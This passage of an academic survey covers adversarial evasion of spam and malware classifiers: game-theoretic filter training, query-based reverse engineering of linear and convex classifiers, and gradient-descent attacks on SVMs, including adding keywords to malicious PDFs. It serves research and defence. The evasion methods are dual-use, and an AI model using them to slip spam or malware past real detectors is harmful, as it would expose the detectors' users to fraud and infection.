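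These conditions replaced an earlier uniqueness theorem in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009), after Kanzow found a flaw in its proof. They are sufficient but may be stricter than necessary. When the product of the penalties was a quarter of the required value, repeated runs still reached the same equilibrium. When the product was even smaller, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

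Training a filter to withstand an attack lowers its performance when no attack comes. Brückner and colleagues measured performance by the F-measure, which combines the share of spam caught with the share of blocked mail that is spam, and equals 1 for a perfect filter. On the email provider's mail, ordinary logistic regression scored 0.957 without an attack and 0.912 against senders who played the equilibrium. The game-trained version scored 0.924 and 0.925. Game training therefore lowered the score by 0.033 without an attack and raised it by 0.013 under one. On a collection of mailing-list messages, it lowered the score by only 0.003 without an attack and raised it by 0.018 under one.

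### The attacker sees the filter first

Simultaneous play is a poor description of a spammer who can test messages on the filter before sending them. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, had already studied a game in which the defender commits to a filter and the attacker replies after seeing it. Economists call this leader-and-follower arrangement a Stackelberg game. The defender solves

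minimise, over w, the defender's cost at (w, ẋ(w)), where ẋ(w) is the attacker's cheapest reply to w

If several replies are equally good for the attacker, the defender plans for the most harmful one. Problems with one optimisation nested inside another are NP-hard even when all the objectives and constraints are linear. Brückner and Scheffer simplified their problem by letting the attacker move a message anywhere in feature space, with a penalty that grows with the squared distance. The best reply is then the L2 attack, which shifts each message along the weight vector, ẋᵢ = xᵢ + τᵢw, and leaves one unknown, τᵢ, per message.

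When the attacker's loss is the score itself and all messages count equally, every τᵢ equals −1/ρ_S, so the attack lowers every score by the same amount, ‖w‖²/ρ_S. If the defender uses the usual SVM loss, planning for this attack amounts to training an SVM with a wider margin for spam than for legitimate mail. The less the attacker is penalised for changing messages, the more the two margins differ.

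Brückner and Scheffer trained several filters on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest part of each of four email collections. They then tested them on later mail, divided into 20 successive periods per collection, and counted the periods in which one filter was significantly better than another. The Stackelberg filter with a logistic loss for the attacker had this record:

| Compared with | Wins | Losses |
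|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 69 | 6 |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 57 | 5 |
| Nash logistic regression | 16 | 14 |

The order of moves thus made little difference on this mail, and the attacker's assumed goal mattered more. A Stackelberg filter trained against an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible won 2 comparisons against the Nash filter and lost 57.

The advantage over ordinary training shrank as the training set grew, and it was slight on the one collection that covered only about three months. The later mail was real and changed for many reasons besides evasion, so the experiment is good evidence that game-trained filters age better when training data are scarce, but weaker evidence that spammers behave as the game assumes.

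### Choosing a filter at random

A defender can make spam filtering harder to predict by switching at random between several filters. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) analyses a defender with two classifiers who uses the first with probability p on each input and the second otherwise. The classifiers disagree on a share Δ of inputs.

In a targeted attack, the attacker crafts an input to evade one of the two classifiers. In their model, this input always evades the chosen classifier and evades the other with probability 1 − Δ. Attacking the first classifier therefore succeeds with probability 1 − Δ + pΔ, and attacking the second with probability 1 − pΔ. The defender minimises the larger of these by setting p = ½, where both equal 1 − Δ/2. An equal split is best even if one classifier is much more accurate than the other.

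Randomising between two classifiers helps little when both are accurate. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 5% of inputs can disagree on at most 10%, so the attack still succeeds at least 95% of the time. Randomising gives no protection against an attacker who can find an input that evades both.

Other attacks are indiscriminate and affect a broad range of inputs. Vorobeychik and Li found that the defender should usually use the more accurate classifier against these attacks. One exception is when the attacker targets whichever classifier the defender uses most, because using both equally often can then draw the attack towards the one that is harder to manipulate.

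They consider ordinary spam closer to an indiscriminate attack, and spear phishing, which aims a fraudulent message at a chosen victim, closer to a targeted one. On this view, switching randomly between classifiers does little to improve an ordinary spam filter. In tests on email from the company Enron, they trained two classifiers on separate halves of the features. Switching between the two made it harder for an attacker to copy the combined filter from its labels, but this advantage shrank with more training data, which tends to make the classifiers agree.

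### Unknown costs and imperfect attackers

A defender who plans for an attacker's best reply has to know what the attacker's changes cost. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledged that neither side is likely to know the other's costs and payoffs, but thought that each could usually estimate them roughly. They also rejected equilibrium strategies, partly because they considered it "highly unrealistic" to expect an opponent to play optimally. Their own filter, however, relies on the attacker choosing the lowest-cost disguise, and the Ling-Spam example shows how badly it can perform when the attacker sends spam unaltered instead.

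Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate the penalty for changes, ρ_S, from data. They trained on samples from the 2,000 oldest messages in each collection and used samples from the next 2,000 to choose the penalties. This worked for the defender's own penalty, but changing ρ_S barely affected the results on those messages, even though the penalties mattered much more for later mail. They concluded that ρ_S is difficult to estimate without labelled examples of the future mail or other knowledge of the senders, and used a fixed value in the remaining experiments.

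The Stackelberg game is a partial answer. Brückner and Scheffer point out that it doesn't require a unique equilibrium or an attacker who is ignorant of the filter, but it does require an attacker who minimises a known cost. A defender could avoid guessing the attacker's goals by preparing for the most damaging change, but Brückner and Scheffer consider this too pessimistic, because a fraudster wants to make money, not to maximise the provider's errors. Their test results support this view. Even worst-case training requires some limit on how far an attacker can change a message, so the defender still has to make an assumption about costs.

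More recent work drops some of these assumptions, often for problems other than spam filtering. *Vulnerability and Defence* (2025), which studies a military game, acknowledges that opponents rarely have complete information about each other's payoffs. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) gives the leader and the follower separate information and applies the game to spear phishing. In *Game of Coding With an Unknown Adversary* (2025), a data collector receives two reports of the same number, one from an adversary, and must decide whether to accept them without knowing how the adversary chose its noise.

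*Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) addresses the difficulty of solving the original prediction game. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the game as a special case of performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they later receive. That framework replaces the attacker's best reply with a general rule linking the model's weights to the resulting data. The rule could describe a clumsy or inconsistent spammer as well as an optimal one, but the defender still has to learn it.

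*Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (2026) assumes the defender lacks a different piece of knowledge. In its main example, a ranger must plan patrols from a prediction of where the elephants are. The poachers know the true locations, can see the patrol plan, and still make the best possible reply to it.

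## How many queries an attacker needs

Dalvi and colleagues assumed the attacker had the trained filter. Most spammers have to learn about a filter by sending it messages and seeing which ones arrive. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek asked how many of these membership queries a spammer needs to find a disguise almost as good as the one a fully informed attacker would choose.

### Near-optimal evasion

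Let x⁰ again be the message the attacker would prefer to send. Lowd and Meek call its minimum evasion distance, measured by the attacker's cost c(x⁰, x), the minimal adversarial cost, or MAC. With continuous features the attacker can only get close to it, and therefore settles for any message x that passes the filter and satisfies

c(x⁰, x) ≤ (1 + e) · MAC

With e = 0.1, the attacker pays at most 10% more than necessary.

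The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and knows the features and the cost of changing them. Lowd and Meek call a family of classifiers ACRE learnable (for "adversarial classifier reverse engineering") if the attacker can always find a message with the minimal adversarial cost (MAC) using a polynomial number of queries, one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The family is ACRE k-learnable if the same limit on queries lets the attacker find a message that costs at most k times the MAC.

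Finding the passing message an attacker most prefers is a narrower goal than reproducing the classifier. An attacker with no preference among messages needs no queries, because they already have one that passes.

### Learning the weights of a linear classifier

For a linear classifier with continuous features, Lowd and Meek's attacker first learns the weights and then uses them to evade the classifier. In the earlier example, the score is g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 1. The attacker wants to send (1, 0, 1), which the filter blocks, and knows that (0, 0, 0) passes, but can't see the weights or scores.

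The attacker starts with the blocked message and changes its features one at a time to match the passing message, until the label flips. Here the first change flips the label, because (1, 0, 1) is blocked and (0, 0, 1) passes. A sign witness for a feature is a pair of messages that differ only in that feature and get different labels. From this pair, the attacker can tell that the feature's weight is non-zero and whether it is positive or negative. The weight of x₁ is positive. Finding the first sign witness takes at most one query per feature.

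Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number changes no labels, so the attacker can set the weight of x₁ to 1 and measure the others against it. A binary search between the two messages, which halves the interval with each query, finds the boundary at x₁ = 0.25. Lowering x₁ by 1 more gives the point (−0.75, 0, 1), which is one unit below the boundary on the attacker's scale.

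From that point, the attacker changes each of the other features on its own, taking larger and larger steps until the label flips, and then uses binary search to find where it flips. If changing a feature by t makes up the one missing unit, the feature's weight is 1/t. Here x₂ must fall by 2 and x₃ must rise by 4, so their weights are −0.5 and 0.25. The attacker now has the weights (1, −0.5, 0.25), which are the true weights divided by 2.

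The last step returns to (1, 0, 1) and changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. If all features cost the same, this is x₁, which must fall by just over 0.75, as in the L1 row of the earlier table. If a unit of x₁ costs 5 and a unit of each other feature costs 1, the ratios for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.25. The attacker then raises x₂ by just over 1.5, which costs about 1.5, whereas changing x₁ would cost about 3.75.

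Some weights may be so small that no reasonable change to the feature flips the label. The attacker can treat such a weight as zero once its ratio to the reference weight falls below the smallest ratio between any two costs, because changing the reference feature is then certain to shift the classifier's score more per unit of cost. The number of queries needed to search along each feature grows only logarithmically with the precision and the ratio between the weights. Lowd and Meek thus proved that linear classifiers with continuous features are ACRE (1 + e)-learnable for every e above zero when the cost is a weighted L1 distance.

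### Words that are present or absent

The search for the weights relies on points such as (−0.75, 0, 1), but a message cannot contain a negative or fractional number of words. When features are Boolean (either 0 or 1), the attacker cannot adjust a feature gradually until the label changes. Some features have no sign witness, because changing them never alters the label of any message.

Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given feature has a sign witness is NP-complete. Suppose a filter gives four words the weights 3, 5, 9 and 14, gives a fifth word the weight 0.5, and blocks a message when the total exceeds 17. The fifth word matters only in a message whose other weights add up to exactly 17. If they add up to 16 or less, the extra 0.5 is not enough to block the message, and if they add up to 18 or more, the filter blocks it anyway. To decide whether the fifth word matters, one must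 therefore decide whether some of the four weights sum to 17. Here 3 and 14 do, but in general this is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, and knowing all the weights does not make it easier.

The attacker does not need to settle it. When every added or removed word costs the same, Lowd and Meek's second method finds a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes. It starts from the passing message and lists every word in which that message differs from x⁰. The attacker then repeats two kinds of edit:

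- undo any single change that the message can do without
- replace any two changes with one new change

The attacker keeps an edit only if the message still passes, and each kept edit lowers the cost by one. The search ends when no edit of either kind works.

To see why the result is within a factor of 2, suppose the best disguise makes m changes that together lower the score by the required amount u. At least one of them must lower it by u/m or more. Now suppose the search has stopped at a message with more than 2m changes. None of these can be undone, so any selection that leaves one out lowers the score by less than u. Take 2m of them and sort them into m pairs. The pairs together fall short of u, so at least one pair lowers the score by less than u/m. The attacker could have replaced that pair with the strongest change from the best disguise, so the search should not have stopped. (If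 the two disguises share some changes, the same argument applies to the rest.)

The argument works only if every change has the same cost, because otherwise replacing two low-cost changes with one high-cost change could raise the total cost. Under that condition, an attacker who doesn't know the weights needs at most twice as many changes as one who does.

### The search on two spam filters

Lowd and Meek tried the second method on the two Hotmail filters from their good word experiments. A spammer could not guess most of the filters' 290,000 or so features, so Lowd and Meek gave the attacker one of three word lists: 23,000 English dictionary words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training mail, or 1,000 random English words. They ran the search 1,000 times for each filter and list, and compared each result with the MAC.

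The search also takes fewer queries if the attacker remembers which changes have failed and does not try them again. The attacker can also divide the current changes into pairs once, rather than test every possible pair for replacement, because at least one of those pairs must be average or worse.

| Word list | Filter | Median words changed | Median cost ÷ MAC | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
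| Dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The median disguise had a cost at most 17% above the MAC, and the worst had a cost 50% above it, within the guaranteed factor of 2. The short lists cut the number of queries roughly tenfold but left out some of the strongest words, so disguises against naive Bayes grew from 23 words to more than 30.

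Naive Bayes was the harder filter to evade in every row. In the worst cases, the attacker had to change more than 700 words to evade it, compared with at most 72 for maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek attribute the difference to the maximum entropy filter having more large weights, which let the attacker evade it by changing fewer words and leave fewer changes to test. This agrees with the earlier finding that even weights protect against an attacker who tries to change as few words as possible.

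The table leaves out the runs in which the attacker found no first sign witness, which were 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs. In these runs, the attacker swapped every word in the body of one message for those of the other without flipping the label, because parts of the message that the simulated attacker could not change were deciding the label. Lowd and Meek expected a real spammer to get round this by editing the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages. All the costs were measured from a single spam message, so the medians reflect different starting points for the search and not the variety of spam.

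### Evasion without learning the boundary

Lowd and Meek's first method recovers the whole boundary of a linear classifier, which n weights and a threshold fully describe. A curved boundary may have no such short description. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues showed in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (preprint 2010, journal version 2012) that near-optimal evasion can still take few queries.

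They studied classifiers in which at least one of the two classes is a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a ball or a cube but not in a ring. Both classes of a linear classifier are convex, since each is one side of a flat surface. An anomaly detector that accepts everything within a certain distance of typical traffic has a convex legitimate class. A filter that blocks a message only when it fails all of several linear tests has a convex malicious class.

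The attacker keeps two numbers, a cost below which every message is known to be blocked and the cost of the cheapest message known to pass. The MAC lies between them. To narrow the gap, the attacker tests a cost in the middle. Because the goal is a ratio, the best middle is the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two bounds. If the bounds start a factor G apart, the number of steps needed to bring them within a factor of 1 + e is

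L = log₂ [ log₂ G / log₂ (1 + e) ], rounded up

Suppose the MAC lies between 1 and 100, and the attacker wants e = 0.1. Then log₂ 100 is about 6.64 and log₂ 1.1 is about 0.1375. Their ratio is about 48.3, whose base-2 logarithm is about 5.6, so the search takes 6 steps. The first test is at cost 10, which leaves a factor of 10 between the bounds whatever the result. The next five steps reduce this factor to about 3.16, 1.78, 1.33, 1.15 and 1.07.

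At each step, the attacker must find out whether any of the infinitely many messages of a given cost C passes. If the malicious class is convex and the cost is a weighted L1 distance, the attacker has to test only the messages that reach cost C by changing a single feature. With n features there are 2n of these, since each feature can be raised or lowered, and they are the corners of the L1 ball around x⁰. Every other message of cost C is a weighted average of corners. For example, if C is 10 and each unit of change has cost 1, the message that raises one feature by 3 and another by 7 is a weighted average of two corners, with 30% weight on raising the first feature by 10 and 70% on raising the second by 10. If the filter blocks both corners, it also blocks this message, because the malicious class is convex.

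So if the filter blocks all 2n corners, C becomes the new lower bound. If it passes one, C becomes the new upper bound and the attacker moves on without testing the rest. The attacker can also drop every direction in which the filter blocked the corner, because by convexity it would also block all messages with smaller changes in that direction. Nelson and colleagues call this a multi-line search, since it amounts to a binary search along many lines at once. With 100 features and 6 steps, it takes at most 200 × 6 = 1,200 queries.

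A second version searches one direction for several steps, then checks the others at the resulting lower bound. This reduces the worst case from the order of Ln queries to the order of L + n√L, but it helps only in long searches. With 100 features and 6 steps, the bound in the paper's proof is 1,206 queries, no better than the simple version. With 20 steps, it is 2,020, compared with 4,000 for the simple version. No method can do better than the larger of n and L in the worst case, so with 100 features, any attacker may need 100 queries.

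The attacker needs few queries to find starting bounds. If the attacker has no passing message, testing corners at rapidly growing costs will find one, and testing at rapidly shrinking costs will establish a lower bound, if one exists. The search can ignore features that the attacker cannot change. Features that the attacker can change at zero cost are harder to handle, because a passing message with zero cost could lie arbitrarily far away in any combination of them.

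At the end of this search, the attacker still knows very little about the filter. About a thousand answers are consistent with many different boundaries, but the attacker has found a single message that evades every classifier still possible, at close to the minimum cost for each. Learning the boundary means ruling out almost all of those classifiers, and Nelson and colleagues cite a proof that this takes a number of queries exponential in n for a general convex class. Nelson's doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), describes near-optimal evasion as partial reverse-engineering.

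The approach is also relevant to filters with more than two labels. *Evasion Attack of Multi-Class Linear Classifiers* (Xiao, Stibor and Eckert, 2012) gave an efficient method for approximating the smallest change that evades a linear classifier with several classes. Such a classifier usually picks the class with the highest linear score, which makes each class convex. The malicious set is therefore convex for an attacker who only wants to leave one class.

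### When the legitimate class is convex

If the convex class is the legitimate one, checking the corners of the L1 ball is not enough, because the legitimate region may touch the middle of a face while the filter blocks every corner. Nelson and colleagues used a randomised method that Bertsimas and Vempala had developed for optimising over a convex set by testing only whether points belong to it.

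The attacker starts from a message known to pass and takes a random walk through the legitimate region. At each step, the attacker picks a random direction and jumps to a random point along it that still passes. After enough steps, the visited points give a sample spread evenly over the region. If any point in the sample has a cost of at most C, the search succeeds. Otherwise the attacker computes the average of the sample, cuts the region through that point, and discards the side that cannot contain a message with a cost of at most C. With high probability, each cut removes at least a third of the volume. If the remaining region becomes small enough and no such message has been found, the attacker concludes that there probably is none.

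For n features, the number of cuts grows roughly as n, each cut needs about n sample points, and each point takes about n³ moves, so the total is of order n⁵, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 features, n⁵ is ten billion. The difficulty therefore does not grow exponentially, but the attack is hardly practical against an email filter.

### Costs other than L1

The randomised method works for any Lp cost with p of at least 1, because it needs only a convex cost. The multi-line search is harder to extend to these costs. An L2 ball is round, so its surface bulges out between any set of tested points, and a legitimate region could lie in any untested bulge. Covering every bulge takes an enormous number of points when n is large.

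For L2, Nelson and colleagues proved that any method needs at least a^((n−2)/2) queries in the worst case, where

a = (1 + e)² / [(1 + e)² − 1]

With 100 features and e = 0.1, a is about 5.8 and the bound exceeds 10³⁷ queries. An attacker willing to accept twice the MAC still needs more than a million queries. Using the 200 corners of the L1 ball instead guarantees only a result within a factor of √n, here 10, of the MAC.

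| Convex class | Attacker's cost | Queries for near-optimal evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Weighted L1 | At most order L + n√L, at least order L + n |
| Malicious | Lp with p below 1 | At most order L + n√L |
| Malicious | L2 | Exponential in n for any fixed e |
| Malicious | Other Lp with p above 1 | Exponential in n if 1 + e is below 2^((p−1)/p), or below 2 for L-infinity |
| Legitimate | Lp with p of at least 1 | At most order n⁵, ignoring logarithms |
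| Legitimate | Lp with p below 1 | Generally hard, because the cost is not convex |

The exponential bounds are for the hardest classifier in the family to evade, which is not a linear one. An attacker who has learned a linear filter's weights by Lowd and Meek's method can put them into the closed-form solution for L2 or L-infinity and needs hardly any more queries. Learning the boundary therefore wastes queries for an L1 attacker facing a curved boundary, but it is useful against a flat one because the same weights work for every distance measure and every message.

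### Where the guarantees fail

If neither class is convex, a multi-line search can still find messages that pass the filter, but it no longer guarantees that they are close to the message the attacker wants to send. A much closer one may lie between corners that the filter blocks. Lowd and Meek give an extreme example with Boolean features, in which the filter passes exactly two messages and blocks all others. An attacker who has been given the farther one can find the closer one only by luck or by trying exponentially many messages. Other rules are easy to learn. For example, if a filter blocks a message only when certain words are present and certain others are absent, changing each word of a blocked message in turn reveals the whole rule in n queries.

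Kernel machines, tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour classifiers can all have non-convex classes. A kernel SVM is linear in a different space, but the attacker cannot choose points freely in that space. Nelson and colleagues left open whether an attacker can evade such machines near-optimally with few queries. Attackers can instead train a surrogate classifier or use label-only searches designed for trees.

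*On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers* (Stevens and Lowd, 2013) studies filters that combine several linear classifiers. Whether the guarantees for convex classes still apply depends on how the filter combines them. If the filter blocks a message only when all its classifiers flag it, the malicious class is convex and the multi-line search works. If one flag is enough, the legitimate class is convex and the attacker must use the n⁵ method. With a majority vote of three, neither class is convex in general.

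Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, showed that finding the best attack on many linear classifiers at once is NP-hard in general when their number grows with the number of features. This computational difficulty remains even when the attacker knows the classifiers fully, so more queries would not remove it.

All the binary searches assume that the filter gives the same message the same label every time. A single wrong label can make the attacker discard the half of the interval that contains the boundary. If errors are independent and affect 10% of queries, the attacker can repeat each query fifteen times and use the majority label. For an attack that needs 1,200 queries, this raises the total to 18,000 and leaves about a 4% chance of any mistake. Repetition works less well against a filter that switches randomly between classifiers, because a message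 on which they split evenly has no majority label. *Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) argues that existing attacks do not suit such random mixtures, and proposes a new one with theoretical guarantees for linear classifiers and two classes.

A filter that changes during the search causes a similar problem, since a lower bound established before the change may be false afterwards. Lowd and Meek asked whether the knowledge that defeats a filter today would be useful tomorrow, and Nelson and colleagues listed filters that learn from the queries themselves as an open problem. The queries can also reveal what the attacker is planning. In a multi-line search they all radiate from x⁰, the message the attacker hopes to send, so a defender who logs them could infer that message.

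Nelson and colleagues also assume that the attacker can submit any point in feature space, which a spammer restricted to real emails cannot always do.

The owner of a filter can limit how many messages each account may test. Under the lower bound, no attacker can be sure of near-optimal evasion with fewer than 290,000 queries against a filter with 290,000 continuous features and a convex malicious class. But that bound applies to the hardest filter of its kind to evade and to an attacker who insists on changing the message almost as little as possible. A spammer who can add a few dozen more words than necessary needs far fewer queries. The good word attacks on the same Hotmail filters needed only about 3,000 to 4,000.

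## Following the gradient to evade support vector machines

Query methods guarantee little against a kernel SVM, because neither class has to be convex. The attack that Biggio and colleagues presented in 2013 offers no guarantee either, but it works on curved boundaries. The attacker computes the score g(x), or an estimate of it, and repeatedly changes the input slightly in the direction that lowers the score fastest. The score must vary smoothly with the input, as it does in kernel SVMs and neural networks but not in decision trees or nearest neighbours.

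### The search step by step

As before, the attacker wants the smallest g(x) with d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max. The gradient ∇g(x) lists how steeply the score rises with each feature. Starting from x⁰, the attacker repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current point and scale it to length 1.
2. Move a fixed distance t in the opposite direction.
3. If the new point exceeds the budget or breaks another rule, such as a pixel leaving the range from 0 to 1, move it back to the edge of the allowed region.
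4. Stop if the score fell by less than a small constant ε.

(The stopping rule printed in the paper seems to have a sign the wrong way round, since it would end the search at the first step that lowered the score.)

For an SVM, the gradient is a weighted sum over the support vectors, ∇g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ ∇k(x, xᵢ), so the attacker only needs the gradient of the kernel:

| Kernel | k(x, xᵢ) | Gradient with respect to x |
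|---|---|---|
| Linear | x·xᵢ | xᵢ |
| Polynomial | (x·xᵢ + c)^p | p (x·xᵢ + c)^(p−1) xᵢ |
| RBF | exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) | −2γ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) (x − xᵢ) |

With a linear kernel, the gradient equals the weight vector w everywhere, so the search follows a straight line until it reaches a limit. With a polynomial kernel, the influence of each support vector changes as x moves. With an RBF kernel, each step moves x away from nearby malicious support vectors and towards nearby legitimate ones.

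Keyword counts can change only by whole numbers. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) change the feature with the steepest slope by one whole step, skipping any change that the problem rules out. This avoids computing the score of every allowed neighbour of x, which takes many evaluations when there are many features. Suppose the slopes for three keyword counts are 0.9, −0.4 and 0.1. Lowering the first count would reduce the score most, but if counts can only rise, the attacker raises the second by one instead. A slope describes only very small changes, so a whole step may overshoot and raise the score. The attacker therefore checks that the score falls before accepting the change.

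### Where the slope vanishes

With an RBF kernel, the gradient nearly vanishes far from the support vectors. For γ = 1 and a single support vector of weight 1, the gradient at distance r has size 2r·e^(−r²), which is about 0.74 at distance 1 but only about 0.0000009 at distance 4. Scaling the gradient to length 1 keeps the steps from shrinking, but that far out each step barely lowers the score, so the stopping rule ends the search.

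An example with one feature shows when this matters. Suppose an SVM with γ = 1 has a malicious support vector at 0 and a legitimate one at 8, both with weight 1:

g(x) = e^(−x²) − e^(−(x−8)²) + b

The attacker starts at x = 1. If b is −0.1, the empty space between the support vectors scores about −0.1, which counts as legitimate, so the attacker only has to get away from the malicious support vector. A change of 0.52 is enough.

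If b is 0.1, the classifier labels the empty space malicious. The score falls from 0.47 towards 0.1 and then levels off. At x = 4, a step of 0.1 would lower the score by less than 0.0000002. Any ordinary stopping rule would have ended the search by then, even though every point between about 6.5 and 9.5 evades the classifier.

This SVM is harder to evade than the one with b = −0.1, because its boundary encloses the legitimate class and the attacker has to imitate a legitimate input. Biggio and colleagues recommend such enclosing boundaries, though they warn that these may cause more false positives. An attacker with a budget of 6 can still evade this SVM, but the stalled search would not find the evasion.

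Regions without training examples also cause trouble when the attacker relies on a surrogate. The training data hardly constrain the score there, so the surrogate and the target may disagree, and a point that evades the surrogate may not evade the target.

### Drawing the search towards legitimate inputs

To deal with both problems, Biggio and colleagues added a mimicry term, which rewards the attacker for approaching known legitimate samples. The search then minimises

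F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n legitimate samples the attacker has collected. It is a kernel density estimate, a smoothed count of how many of those samples lie near x. The bandwidth h sets how far each sample's influence reaches, and λ sets the term's weight relative to the score.

Suppose the attacker in the example knows one legitimate sample, at 8, and uses λ = 1 and h = 10. At x = 4, the mimicry term has a slope of about 0.067, roughly 37,000 times the slope of the SVM's score. This moves the search across the flat region to where the score falls again.

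The term has little effect if its slope is tiny compared with the score's. Biggio and colleagues advise choosing λ so that λ/(nh) is at least comparable to the range of g. In their PDF experiment, they used at most 50 legitimate samples and h = 10, so nh was at most 500, and they set λ to 500.

The mimicry term mostly slows an attack on a linear classifier. Biggio and colleagues trained a linear SVM on 100 images of handwritten 3s and 7s, then altered a 3 until the SVM labelled it a 7. Without the mimicry term, the score fell quickly and the image still looked little like a 7. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly, so the attacker had to change the image more to reach the same score, and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

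Mimicry can also make the search miss evading instances in empty regions, as Biggio and colleagues point out. If b is −0.1 in the example, the attacker does not need to approach the legitimate sample. This drawback is greatest when the budget is small, because the search may use up the budget before reaching the legitimate samples.

### Adding keywords to PDF files

The main test of the attack used 500 malicious PDF files from a collection called Contagio and 500 legitimate files from the web. Each feature counted one of about 100 keywords, which mark the types of object in a file, and Biggio and colleagues capped every count at 100. As in the PDF test by Demontis and colleagues, the attacker could only add keywords, here up to 50 per file. (Attackers of deployed PDF detectors must also produce a working file.)

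Biggio and colleagues split the files at random into training and test halves, repeated this five times and averaged the results. They measured how many malicious files the classifier missed when its false positive rate was 0.5%. Each test half had about 250 legitimate files, so that rate allowed roughly one false positive, and a single unusual file could shift the threshold noticeably.

An attacker with full knowledge almost always evaded the linear SVM by adding 5 to 10 keywords. Consistent with the L1 formula, the attack kept raising the count of the keyword with the most useful weight, usually "/Linearized". Evading the RBF SVM took more keywords, but the attack still got more files through as the budget grew.

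Another attacker knew the features and the type of classifier but not the trained model. This attacker trained a surrogate on 100 files labelled by the target, a fifth as many as the target was trained on, and was only slightly less successful. Using the true labels instead gave similar results, since the target classified nearly every file correctly. The surrogate's files came from the same collection as the target's training files, so an attacker who has to gather files elsewhere might train a worse surrogate.

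Mimicry made attacks on the linear SVM less successful, as in the digit example. Against an RBF SVM with γ = 1, it considerably helped an attacker with full knowledge, because the search without mimicry had been stopping at points that the SVM still flagged. It gave little benefit to an attacker with a surrogate of the same SVM.

Neural networks with one hidden layer at first seemed much harder to evade than the SVMs. Their output passes through a sigmoid function, g = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), where h is the network's unscaled score. The gradient therefore contains the factor g(1 − g), which is 0.25 when g is 0.5 but only about 0.0001 when g is 0.9999. Each hidden unit contributes a similar factor. The score was almost flat around many malicious files, so the plain search could not start from them. Mimicry gave the search a direction to follow, and attacks on the networks became more successful whether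 the attacker had full or limited knowledge. Flat gradients later made some deep networks seem harder to evade than they were, too.

### When gradient descent fails

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, studied how the success of the plain search depends on γ. They trained RBF SVMs to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits and counted an attack as successful if the label changed within 30 steps. For 3s and 4s from MNIST, the results were:

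| γ | Accuracy without attack | 3s relabelled as 4s | 4s relabelled as 3s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.025 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 100% |
| 0.035 | 99.6% | 76.0% | 98.1% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 82.5% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 11.8% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 5.3% | 1.6% |

The success rate fell sharply while accuracy stayed almost constant. On Spambase, a collection of emails, the share of spam that evaded the filter fell more gradually, from 41.8% at γ = 0.2 to 13.3% at γ = 100, while accuracy stayed between 91% and 93%. Every attack succeeded against the linear SVMs trained on the digits.

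This happens because, as in the one-feature example, a larger γ makes each support vector's influence fade over a shorter distance, which leaves a flat gap between the classes. The search moves an input away from its own class without bringing it close enough to the other. In a test with two features and γ = 10,000, some inputs even moved away from the boundary.

Han and Rubinstein looked for a way to predict this without running an attack. They measured the distance from each support vector to the nearest one of the opposite class, and calculated the share of these distances that were at most 2/√γ. A low share usually meant that few attacks succeeded, but a high share was less informative. When they altered 1s from another set of digits to make them look like 0s, the share was 98.3% at γ = 0.06, but only 8.0% of attacks succeeded.

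They also designed a different search for multiclass SVMs that pick the class with the highest score. It uses gradient descent to reduce the quotient fᵢ/fⱼ, where fᵢ is the score of the current label and fⱼ is the score of the runner-up. As long as both scores are positive, the label changes when the quotient falls below 1. Lowering fᵢ alone can fail because fⱼ may fall with it, leaving the ranking unchanged.

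Gradient descent evaded two SVMs trained to recognise all ten MNIST digits, with γ = 0.5, 24.4% and 23.7% of the time. The quotient attack succeeded every time on the same SVMs, with an average L1 change of about 18, equivalent to turning 18 of the 784 pixels from black to white. Gradient descent's low success rates therefore reflected a poor search, since the SVMs were easy to evade.

The quotient attack can search in the wrong direction when the runner-up's score is negative, because raising the current label's score then lowers the quotient. This happened on the other set of digits, where the attack succeeded 71.2% of the time, compared with 38.2% for gradient descent. The method cannot attack a two-class SVM, because the two scores are opposites and their quotient is always −1. Han and Rubinstein's experiments therefore don't show how many of the two-class SVMs in the table a better search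 would evade.

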